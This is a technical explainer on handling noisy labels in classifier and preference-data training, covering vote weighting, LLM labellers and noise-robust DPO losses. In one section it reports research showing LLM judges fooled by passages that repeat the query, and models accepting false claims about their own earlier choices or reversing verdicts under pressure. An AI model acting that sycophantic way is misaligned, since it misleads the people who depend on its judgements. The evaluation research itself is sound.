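A company training a classifier has to decide whether to buy a second and third label for the same item or to label new items. Under uniform noise with error rate ε, n labels are worth about n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. If the company can afford 300 labels and a quarter of them will be wrong, labelling 300 different items gives the equivalent of 75 clean labels. Taking the majority of three labels on each of 100 items gives 100 labels with a 16% error rate, worth about 47 clean ones. If unlabelled items are free, labelling new items is better at every error rate.

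Collecting three votes per item can be the better purchase when the items themselves cost money, for example because someone has to write the prompts. With 25% errors, this happens once an item costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a label. The threshold is about 4 times the price of a label with 10% errors and 0.7 times with 40% errors, so noisier labels make repetition worthwhile at lower item prices.

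This calculation applies to training, where a classifier can pool similar items. A test set needs the right label on each item, so repeated votes are more useful there. Raters also need to label some of the same items so that we can measure their agreement and find out whose votes deserve more weight.

### Weighting the votes

A simple majority vote counts a random rater's label as much as a careful rater's. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each rater's reliability from the labels alone. In their example, five anaesthetists assessed 45 patients on a four-point scale. The method works the same way for ads. In the table below, R means relevant and I means irrelevant.

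| Ads | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Rater E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | R | R | R | R | R | R |
| 3 and 4 | R | R | I | R | R | R |
| 5, 6 and 7 | I | I | I | R | R | I |
| 8 | I | I | R | R | R | R |

Suppose A and B read the ads, C tosses a coin, and D and E always click "relevant". The company doesn't know this. Ad 8 is irrelevant, but the raters accept it by three votes to two.

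The method starts by treating the majority's answers as provisionally correct. Five ads then count as relevant and three as irrelevant.

Next it calculates how often each rater chooses "relevant" for each group. Adding one imaginary answer of each kind to every count keeps these estimates from reaching 0% or 100%, which is useful with so few ads. Rater A chose "relevant" for four of the five provisionally relevant ads, so the estimate is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%.

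| Rater | "Relevant" on relevant ads | "Relevant" on irrelevant ads |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 71% | 20% |
| C | 57% | 20% |
| D and E | 86% | 80% |

The third step is to judge every ad again with these rates. For ad 8, the odds that it is irrelevant start at 3 to 5, or 0.6, because three of the eight ads are provisionally irrelevant. Rater A clicked "irrelevant", which A does on 80% of irrelevant ads and 29% of relevant ones, so the odds go up by a factor of 2.8. B's vote has the same effect. C's "relevant" multiplies the odds by 0.35 (20% divided by 57%). D and E multiply them by only 0.93 each, because they click "relevant" almost regardless of the ad. The result is

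0.6 × 2.8 × 2.8 × 0.35 × 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 1.4

so the probability that ad 8 is irrelevant is about 59%.

The method then repeats the second and third steps until the numbers settle. An ad that is 59% likely to be irrelevant now counts as 0.59 of an irrelevant ad and 0.41 of a relevant one. In the second round the probability for ad 8 rises to 78%, and in the third to 85%. C's vote loses influence as its factor moves from 0.35 to 0.65, because a factor of 1 would mean no influence.

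In the simulations by Vuurens and colleagues, this method beat a simple majority vote when up to about 60% of workers were spammers, and lost to it above that. Its advantage came from fixed-answer and sloppy workers, whose mistakes are easy to discount because they repeat. Disagreement between the two methods can also show where more votes would be useful. When the researchers bought up to three extra votes for only the disputed items, accuracy rose by 3.5% and the total number of votes by 4%.

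### When bad raters are the majority

*Learning to love diligent trolls* tested latent class analysis, a close relative of the method, on harder cases. Ilagan simulated 50 users who marked 200 chatbot messages as safe or unsafe, with five users per message. In the worst cases, 45 of the 50 were trolls. Latent class analysis sorts the messages into two groups by their pattern of votes, so trolls who almost always give the wrong answer split the messages as cleanly as honest users would.

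However, the votes can't show which group is the safe one. Ilagan assumed it was the larger group, which is reasonable for a decent chatbot's messages. No similar assumption works for preference labels when the order of the responses is random, because each position wins about half the time. In that case, a few gold questions would show which group is which.

When trolls answered at random, the method sometimes did worse than a simple majority vote, partly because many messages received no honest votes. With five honest users among 50, this happens to about 58% of messages, and no way of counting votes can recover an honest answer for them. Ilagan found that collecting more votes per message helped.

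Raters who always give the same answer cause a different problem. The software needs both answers from every user, so anyone who always clicks "safe" must be removed before the analysis can run. The most easily recognised kind of careless rater is therefore excluded routinely.

### Mistakes that votes can't correct

All of these methods assume that raters make their mistakes independently once the right answer is fixed. Suppose instead that 80% of raters misunderstand a certain kind of item. Additional votes then make the wrong answer look more certain. A single label on such an item is wrong 80% of the time, a majority of three 90%, and a majority of five 94%.

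Even a modest share of such items limits how much voting can reduce errors. Suppose 25% of all labels are wrong, but two-fifths of the errors come from a tenth of the items, which every rater gets wrong. A majority of five is then wrong on 13% of items, compared with 10% if all errors were independent, and adding more votes cannot bring the rate below 10%. This limit may be higher at eBay, where an expert rejected far more labels than independent errors would explain.

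*Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* gives an example from web search. Some people type a query only to reach a particular site. Raters who don't recognise such queries will underrate that site, and collecting more labels from the same raters won't help. Weighted voting can make the problem worse because it gives more weight to raters who agree with each other. A lone specialist who understands the item will look unreliable, and raters who secretly consult the same chatbot will gain weight.

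### Language models as labellers

Replacing the raters with a language model removes boredom and haste, and also changes the price of labelling. The same paper by Thomas and colleagues compares GPT-4 with three groups of people who labelled results for Bing, using searchers' judgements of their own results as the standard.

| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Cost per label | Labels in a given time |
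|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times | 1/15 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times | 1/100 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 times |

GPT-4 was more accurate than Microsoft's own staff at less than a hundredth of the cost, though these figures come from Microsoft's private experiments with its best prompt. Accuracy was measured against the searchers' own verdicts, which is stronger evidence than agreement with other raters, because a model can match another rater's labels only by copying that rater's mistakes too. Since late 2022, Bing has used language models, together with expert human labellers, for most of its offline measurements.

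The model's agreement with human labels depends heavily on the prompt. The researchers tried 32 versions of their instructions on 3,000 pairs from an older TREC collection, and kappa between the model's labels and the original ones ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. In earlier work they cite, crowd workers reached 0.24 to 0.52 on documents from this collection, and workers in a supervised laboratory reached 0.58. Asking the model to rate topic and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade raised kappa by 0.21 on average. When the researchers reworded the best prompt in 42 ways without changing its meaning, kappa still varied from 0.50 to 0.72. A company therefore needs some reliable human labels to choose the prompt, even if the model labels everything else.

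In a 2026 advertising study, Rokon and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human labels on Walmart's five-grade scale 68.2% of the time and Claude 3 did so 70.1% of the time, while two human annotators agreed 89% of the time. Models that they trained on Walmart's own labels did better, reaching 87–89%. The smallest of these has 184 million parameters and takes about five milliseconds per ad. Together, the trained models have produced over 150 million labels and cut the waiting time from five days to between one and three hours.

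GPT-4 and Claude 3 are several generations old, so the 20-point gap is weak evidence about current models. Some of the gap also reflects Walmart's own conventions about what counts as "Excellent", which a general model has no access to. The trained models had learned those conventions from 1.2 million labelled pairs, which would cost $600,000 at 50 cents each. The smallest model already reached 81% with 50,000 pairs, which would cost $25,000 to label.

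This test also uses the human labels as the standard, which makes the 89% hard to interpret. If two annotators err independently and agree on 89% of items, each is wrong on nearly 6%, and even a perfect model would match only about 94% of the labels. But if the annotators share a misunderstanding, a model trained on their labels scores higher by repeating it.

*Auto-Features* (November 2026) used a more recent general model, Gemini 3.6 Flash with access to Google Search, to link phrases in car adverts to a list of about 16 features. Agreement between the model and people (kappa 0.68, on 1,301 records) was slightly higher than agreement between two people (0.64). The figure for two people comes from only 108 tasks, so the paper concludes only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator. On that evidence, a current model without special training can replace an ordinary rater,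 at least for a fairly factual task.

### Models that react to the wrong thing

A language model can agree with human assessors on most passages and still accept too many as relevant. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models' labels for about 4,200 passages from two TREC collections with those of professional assessors. The best model, GPT-4o, gave the same yes-or-no answer as the assessors 79% of the time. Most of the models accepted too many passages. The assessors had judged 33% of the passages relevant, whereas the larger models judged between 31% and 84% relevant, depending on the model and prompt. With the simplest prompt, the assessors agreed with 92% of GPT-4's rejections but only 56% of its acceptances.

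Many of the wrongly accepted passages contained the words of the query without answering it. To test whether the words were the cause, the researchers made passages of 100 random English words and inserted the query at a random point. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages the highest grade. Other prompts reduced the problem, and GPT-4o largely avoided it. The query misled all nine models more easily when it appeared in a real but irrelevant passage than in random words.

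These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The weakness matters especially for advertising, because advertisers write the text that the model judges and have a reason to repeat the query if doing so earns a better label. Alaofi and colleagues acknowledge that matching words also influence human raters, but an advertiser can't test thousands of wordings on people overnight.

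*Aligning to Illusions* reports a different weakness in preference labels from language models. Wu had fifteen models choose between responses in 200 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. In the next turn of the conversation, Wu calmly attributed the opposite choice to the model and asked it to explain. Nine of the fifteen accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. The human participants did far worse, missing 91% of swaps, but they could not see their first answer, while the models still had theirs in the conversation.

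When Wu removed the models' written reasons and left only their choices, four models did significantly worse. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52% of false attributions, up from 1.5%. When Wu told the models that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the median model changed its choice in 91% of cases.

Wu's conclusion that language models offer no remedy for unreliable human raters goes further than the experiment supports. A company that collects labels can avoid pressuring the model by asking for each choice once, in a fresh conversation, without expressing an opinion. The result is a reason not to let a model discuss its verdicts with people who want a particular outcome. The experiment didn't measure how many of the first verdicts were wrong.

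### Why a model's errors follow a pattern

A rater who labels by tossing a coin makes random mistakes, so the same item may get a different label next time. A language model set to choose its most probable answer will usually repeat its mistake on the same item and tend to make it on similar ones. A classifier trained on the model's labels learns these mistakes, such as accepting ads that repeat the query, just as BERT learned the mistakes of the keyword rules. Unlike random errors, these mistakes don't cancel out as the dataset grows.

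Asking the model several times doesn't solve this. In the Bing study, telling GPT-4 to simulate five judges and averaging their grades lowered kappa by an average of 0.13. Using different models may help with some errors. But in the study by Alaofi and colleagues, all nine models, from four companies, showed the same link between query words and wrongly accepted passages, so a vote among them would have kept that mistake.

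An ordinary audit can easily miss such a pattern. If irrelevant ads that repeat the query make up 5% of the data, a random sample of 200 ads contains about ten of them, and a model that gets all ten wrong loses only five points of accuracy. A sample of 200 ads that were all of this kind would expose the problem. Alaofi and colleagues recommend this kind of targeted test alongside the usual measures of agreement.

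A much smaller number of human labels is still useful here. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024) proposes using human checks to estimate the uncertainty of results based on model-made labels. The checkers have to be careful, and preferably know what the searcher wanted, because when a careless rater disagrees with the model, you can't tell which of them is wrong.

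## Can the training method correct for the noise that remains?

Gold questions, filters and extra votes leave some wrong labels in a dataset, and engineers seldom know which ones. But if engineers know what share of the labels is wrong, they can change the training loss so that the errors cancel out on average. This correction is exact only when the errors are random and their rate is known, whereas paid raters' errors often follow patterns and engineers have to estimate the rate. In tests on raters' real mistakes, corrections have helped much less than in simulations.

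### A loss that is right on average

Bucarelli and colleagues credit the standard correction to a 2013 paper by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues. Let ℓ(label) be the ordinary loss for the recorded label, and ℓ(opposite label) the loss if the rater had given the other answer. With a share ε of the labels wrong at random, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(label) − εℓ(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, let y be the clean label and y′ the wrong one. The dataset contains y with probability 1 − ε and y′ with probability ε, so the corrected loss is on average

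{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(y) − εℓ(y′)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(y′) − εℓ(y)]} / (1 − 2ε)

The two terms with ℓ(y′) cancel, which leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(y) / (1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, the average is ℓ(y), the loss on the clean label.

The loss on individual labels varies widely around the average. Suppose an ad is relevant and the classifier gives "relevant" a probability of 90%, so the loss on the clean label is 0.105.

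| Wrong labels (ε) | Weight on the recorded label | Weight on the opposite label | Corrected loss if the label is right | Corrected loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.125 | −0.125 | −0.17 | 2.58 |
| 25% | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.99 | 3.40 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | −4.29 | 6.70 |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | −9.78 | 12.19 |

Every row averages 0.105. At 40% noise, however, training has to estimate that small number by averaging losses of about −4 and 7, which takes eight times as many labels as at 25% noise for the same precision. With too few labels, chance determines much of what the model learns.

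### Robust DPO and label smoothing

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It scores each response by how much more likely the chatbot is to write it now than before DPO training, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between two responses' scores.

If m is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, the DPO loss is −ln σ(m). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, put this loss into the corrected formula. Reversing the label adds exactly m to the loss, so their robust version simplifies to

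−ln σ(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]m

Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds the opposite-label term instead of subtracting it. The loss is (1 − ε)ℓ(label) + εℓ(opposite label), which for DPO equals

−ln σ(m) + εm

Robust DPO thus favours larger margins than plain DPO, and label smoothing favours smaller ones. Suppose careful raters would always prefer the same kind of response, but 25% of the labels are wrong. Over many similar pairs, plain DPO learns a 75% probability that the better response is preferred, a margin of 1.10. Label smoothing lowers this to 62.5%, a margin of 0.51, while robust DPO pushes it towards 100%. Random errors already shrink the margin. Smoothing shrinks it further but keeps the responses in the right order, while robust DPO reverses the shrinkage.

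Smoothing is safer than robust DPO when a large network memorises individual pairs. Smoothing stops increasing the margin m on a pair once the chatbot gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 − ε, whereas robust DPO keeps increasing it, even if the label is wrong, because its loss keeps falling as m grows. On similar pairs, the effects of right and wrong labels offset each other, but a network that can tell the pairs apart can fit each label separately.

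A third option puts the error rate inside the logarithm:

−ln[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]

This loss differs on average from the clean loss, but *When Human Preferences Flip* proves that both lead to the same best model, given the correct error rates and unlimited data. The table compares how strongly one label affects the margin under each method, with ε set to 25%. A negative number means that training reduces the margin.

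| Probability the chatbot gives the recorded choice | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | Error rate inside the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.45 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.55 | 0.03 |

In the top row, the label strongly contradicts the chatbot's current preference and may well be wrong. Robust DPO still adjusts the chatbot most in response to such a label and relies on correct labels elsewhere to compensate. The third option gives the label almost no weight, which helps if the label is wrong but slows learning if the chatbot is wrong.

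Chowdhury and colleagues proved a limit on robust DPO's error for a simplified chatbot with d adjustable parameters and n labels. The limit is proportional to

[1/(1 − 2ε)] × √(d/n)

The correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the lost information, so keeping the error constant as noise increases takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, where ε is the probability that a label is flipped. The same factor applies to classifiers. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that dropping the division by 1 − 2ε doesn't change the best model. This keeps the swings in the loss bounded, but it also multiplies the useful signal by 1 − 2ε, which shrinks it.

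*When Human Preferences Flip* simulated flipped labels and found that the advantage disappeared at high noise. The researchers trained the small language model Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, and measured how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% |
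| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% |

Robust DPO may have fallen below 50% because of the large weights at 40% noise. But the label flips also depended on features such as length, which violates the method's assumption of uniform noise.

### Where the error rate comes from

Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that engineers know ε, and suggest trying several values in practice and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. Guessing too high is riskier than guessing too low. Suppose careful raters prefer response A 90% of the time and 20% of labels are wrong, so A gets 74% of the recorded votes. The corrected loss then aims for a probability of

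(0.74 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With the correct ε of 20%, the corrected preference probability is 90%. With an ε of 10%, it is 80%, so some of the shrinkage toward 50% remains. With an ε of 30%, it is 110%, which no model can reach, so training keeps increasing the margin without limit.

The most direct way to estimate ε is to have experts relabel a random sample. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, 200 expert labels give an estimate within about six points either way. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, used such a clean set to estimate a separate error rate for each class. For ads, their method would work as follows:

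1. Train a classifier on the noisy labels.
2. Run it on the expert-labelled ads and average its probabilities for each class. It might give "relevant" an average of 80% on truly relevant ads and 30% on irrelevant ones.
3. Train a second classifier to predict the clean label, and convert its output with these rates before comparing it with a noisy label. If it thinks an ad is 90% likely to be relevant, the predicted chance of a recorded "relevant" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%.
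4. Include the expert labels in the same training without converting them.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on IMDB film reviews. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest at eleven levels from 0% to 100%. When the corrupted labels were random, the correction reduced the average error only from 26.7% to 25.0%, as expected if the correct label is still the most common one despite the noise. When the labels were systematically reversed, it reduced the error from 49.2% to 25.2%. Much of that gain came from levels at which most labels were wrong, where the clean labels made it possible to detect the reversal. Careless raters are unlikely to produce data in which most labels are wrong.

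Without experts, engineers can estimate ε from the raters' agreement. Bucarelli and colleagues showed that, for K equally common answers and two equally good raters who make independent, uniform errors,

ε = (1 − 1/K)(1 − √κ)

where κ is kappa, their agreement corrected for chance. With two answers, this is the same as the equal-error formula applied earlier to Anthropic's data, and 63% agreement again gives about 25% wrong labels. Since ε also equals s(1 − 1/K) when random answers cause all the errors, the random share is simply

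s = 1 − √κ

A kappa of 0.25 therefore implies that half the answers are random, whether raters choose between two responses or among five grades.

A later paper by Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, extends the formula to raters of unequal quality. For two raters with random shares s₁ and s₂, its result simplifies to

κ₁₂ = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

Three raters are enough to work out the share of items each one answers at random. Suppose kappa is 0.72 between the first and second raters, 0.36 between the first and third, and 0.32 between the second and third. Then 1 − s₁ = √(0.72 × 0.36 / 0.32) = 0.9, so the first rater answers 10% of items at random. The same calculation gives 20% for the second and 60% for the third, which identifies the third as the careless rater without any gold questions.

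The raters' errors must still be independent, so the method can't correct misunderstandings that raters share. Its main version also requires symmetric errors: raters must mistake relevant ads for irrelevant ones as often as the reverse, which isn't true of a rater who always gives the same answer. Engineers must also know how often each answer is correct, which is easy for preference pairs shown in random order but not for rare, offensive ads.

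Bucarelli and colleagues use the estimated error rates to turn the votes into probabilities. If each of three raters errs 25% of the time on a two-way choice, a 2–1 vote becomes a 75% label and a unanimous vote a 96% label. On CIFAR-10N, the photographs labelled by Mechanical Turk workers, training on these probabilities gave 79.4% accuracy in the first paper, while training on majority votes gave 74.0%. In the later paper, the gap on the same dataset was only 0.4 points.

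The later paper also tested the method on tweets by members of parliament, each labelled positive, negative or neutral by at least three people. The method beat majority voting by 0.7 points in English and Greek and 2.3 points in Spanish. These gains are weak evidence, because each language had only 500 tweets, with a tenth kept for testing, so a single tweet changes the score by about two points.

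### Error rates that differ from pair to pair

A single error rate can be wrong for nearly every item, which makes the correction too strong where most labels are right and too weak where many are wrong. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with 5% wrong labels, and half are hard, with 45%. The average is 25%. The target probability for the better response should be 100% on every pair, but a loss corrected with the average rate has a target of 140% on the easy pairs, which is impossible, and 60% on the hard pairs.

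Estimating a separate error rate for each pair is harder, because errors and honest disagreement can produce the same votes. If A gets 60% of the votes, careful raters may really split 60–40, or they may all prefer A while 40% of the labels are wrong. Collecting more votes from the same raters can't distinguish these cases. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work for the general result that item-dependent error rates usually can't be determined from noisy labels alone. Every method therefore needs either clean labels or an assumption about how errors arise.

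*When Human Preferences Flip* assumes that errors depend on a few measurable features. Its method, FA-DPO, estimates the chance that each pair's label is flipped from the responses' lengths, the probabilities the chatbot assigns them, and their reward scores. It uses this estimate as the error rate inside the logarithm of the loss. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the chatbot and updating the estimates. If the estimated chance exceeds 50%, training pushes the chatbot towards the response that the rater rejected.

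With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 54.1% for the best of five other methods. But its accuracy was lower with only 10% flipped, at 67.2%, which suggests that the flips didn't hinder it much. The researchers generated the flips with a model that used the same kinds of features as FA-DPO, and flipped a label only when its calculated probability of being flipped exceeded 80%. To make the test harder, they let FA-DPO use only length, but the flips still followed a regular pattern it could discover, unlike the labels of a rater who clicks without reading.

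Without added flips, FA-DPO still ranked more pairs correctly than plain DPO, 73.1% against 68.2%. But its responses beat the original chatbot's only about as often as plain DPO's did, 66.9% against 67.0%. The paper's proof that the estimated flip rates converge quickly assumes that the chatbot already predicts the clean preferences accurately, which is what the training is supposed to achieve.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) judges each label using the chatbot's margin for the pair, which measures how much the chatbot favors the response labeled better. The method considers three cases: the label is right, it is reversed, or neither response is clearly better. It compares the pair's margin with a running average for other pairs. A margin far above average is evidence that the label is right, one far below average is evidence that it is reversed, and one near the average is weak evidence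 either way. The method then combines ordinary DPO for the first case, reversed DPO for the second and a loss that keeps the margin small for the third, weighting each by the estimated probability of its case. Training starts with plain DPO because early margins contain little information.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's responses beat plain DPO's 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. A reward model judged most of these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 responses from one benchmark, PLC-DPO had a win rate of 56.75% and ROPO, a rival method, had 56.5%, so part of PLC-DPO's lead may depend on the judge. The gains came largely from reversing labels. When PLC-DPO could not reverse them, its average win rate in one set of tests fell from 59.0% to 51.6%.

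The method also puts a lot of weight on "reversed" even when few labels are wrong. The average weight was 26.5% when Cho and colleagues swapped 5% of the labels, and 47% when they swapped 30%. The weight rises with the noise but starts far too high to serve as an estimate of ε, and Cho and colleagues warn against reading it as one. The weight may be too high partly because the method compares each margin with the average, so some pairs fall well below it even if every label is right.

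PLC-DPO also distinguishes poorly between hard pairs and wrong labels. With 20% of the labels swapped, a swapped pair had a higher "reversed" weight than an unswapped one in 73% of comparisons. If the weights in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, reversing the 20% of pairs with the highest weights would correct about 8 labels in every 100 but make about 12 correct ones wrong, raising the share of wrong labels from 20% to 23%. PLC-DPO does less damage than such a reversal would because it adjusts its confidence from pair to pair and never fully reverses most labels.

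A correct label on an unusual item, such as eBay's model-railway part, looks suspicious for the same reason a careless label does, which is that the model predicts a different one. Reversing the correct label removes some of the most useful information in the dataset.

### Calibrating with a few clean labels

CleanRM (Pan and colleagues, October 2026) uses some clean labels instead of relying on the model's own predictions. It works with verdicts on single responses and estimates two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a rater marks it as bad if it is good, and ν, the chance that a rater marks it as good if it is bad.

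1. A small network reads a language model's numerical representation of the response and guesses μ and ν.
2. The method converts each recorded verdict r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the clean one, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). With μ at 20% and ν at 10%, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. These odd values average exactly 1 over good responses and 0 over bad ones.
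3. It matches the corrected verdicts with the clean ones as cheaply as possible, a calculation called optimal transport. A match is cheap if the responses are similar and their verdicts agree.
4. It adjusts the small network's guesses to lower the total cost, and repeats the process.
5. It trains the reward model on the corrected loss, using the two estimated rates for each response in place of a single ε.

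The researchers kept 5% of the training data clean and corrupted the rest. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one global error rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
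| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On HelpSteer, nearly half of the improvement over no correction came from using separate error rates. Clean labels were not enough by themselves. The 2018 method of Hendrycks and colleagues, which uses clean labels but estimates one error rate per class, reached only 0.076, while the best method without clean labels reached 0.286.

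CleanRM may need fewer clean labels than the 5% suggests. On UltraFeedback, R² stayed above 0.47 with a fifth of the clean set and error rates of 20%. For a dataset the size of Walmart's, with 1.2 million labelled pairs, 5% would be 60,000 expert labels, and a fifth of that 12,000. Rare items remain a problem, because a small clean set may contain few or no examples similar to them.

Pan and colleagues simulated the errors in this experiment. They trained a reward model on the original labels and used its predictions to set each label's chance of being flipped. The errors were therefore a regular function of the response, so another network can learn them more easily than errors caused by one person's boredom or misunderstanding. The "clean" labels were the datasets' original labels, including any mistakes the labellers had made.

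CleanRM evaluates one response at a time, so it fits yes-or-no relevance labels better than comparisons between chatbot responses. Raters giving relevance labels may err at different rates on good and bad ads. The researchers leave extending the method to comparisons for future work.

### Delete suspect pairs or reverse them?

Engineers can also clean the dataset before training instead of changing the loss. Yeh and Li compared thirteen cleaning methods on four preference datasets, training Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned version. Five of the methods for finding suspect pairs had two versions, one that deleted the pairs and one that reversed their labels. Deletion won 16 of the 20 comparisons, judged by the average score a separate reward model gave the trained model's responses.

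The most reliable method asked six reward models to vote and treated a label as suspect if most of them disagreed with it:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs deleted | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing suspect labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 60% are wrong, 40% will still be wrong after the reversal, so deleting the pairs instead loses little. If 90% are wrong, reversal leaves only 10% wrong, which makes the pairs useful for training. This may explain why reversal worked better than deletion on Anthropic's dataset when the vote against a label had to be unanimous.

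Many suspect pairs also have problems that a reversed label can't fix. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the vote had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some of the flagged labels were correct. In Anthropic's dataset, both responses in a pair were sometimes harmful, and training on either choice taught the chatbot something bad.

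The gains from cleaning don't show how many labels were wrong. One of the thirteen methods didn't use the labels at all and kept the 6,000 most complex prompts, yet it beat the uncleaned data on three of the four datasets. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without clean labels, they can't count how many good pairs each method discards. The reward models that voted may also favour the same kinds of responses as the one that scored the results. However, GPT-4o also judged the chatbots trained after majority deletion to be at least as good in 65–77% of comparisons, though ties counted in their favour, so a chatbot that had not improved would also have scored above 50%.

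### Robust training on real labels

Yeh and Li's benchmark also tested robust DPO on data without artificial flips, including Anthropic's data, which contains real mistakes by crowd workers. Before cleaning, robust DPO scored lower than plain DPO on all four datasets, with 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic's data and 5.81 against 6.51 on HelpSteer2. Deleting the pairs that a majority of reward models ranked opposite to the label raised robust DPO's score on every dataset, but the score was still lower than plain DPO's on the uncleaned data.

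If random errors were the main problem in these datasets, a well-chosen correction should have helped. The result makes more sense if many labels are contested or follow a shared pattern, since robust DPO then increases margins that should have stayed small. The correction may still be useful for real raters, because its results depend on the chosen error rate and the reward model's scores are only a rough measure of quality.

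PLC-DPO includes a third case, in which neither response is clearly better. Cho and colleagues compared the weight it gives this case with real disagreement in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair. The average weight was 8.1% for unanimous pairs, 9.0% for pairs on which people disagreed, and 10.0% for pairs that most people called a tie. The weights are in the right order, but they differ so little that one can tell little about any particular pair from its weight.
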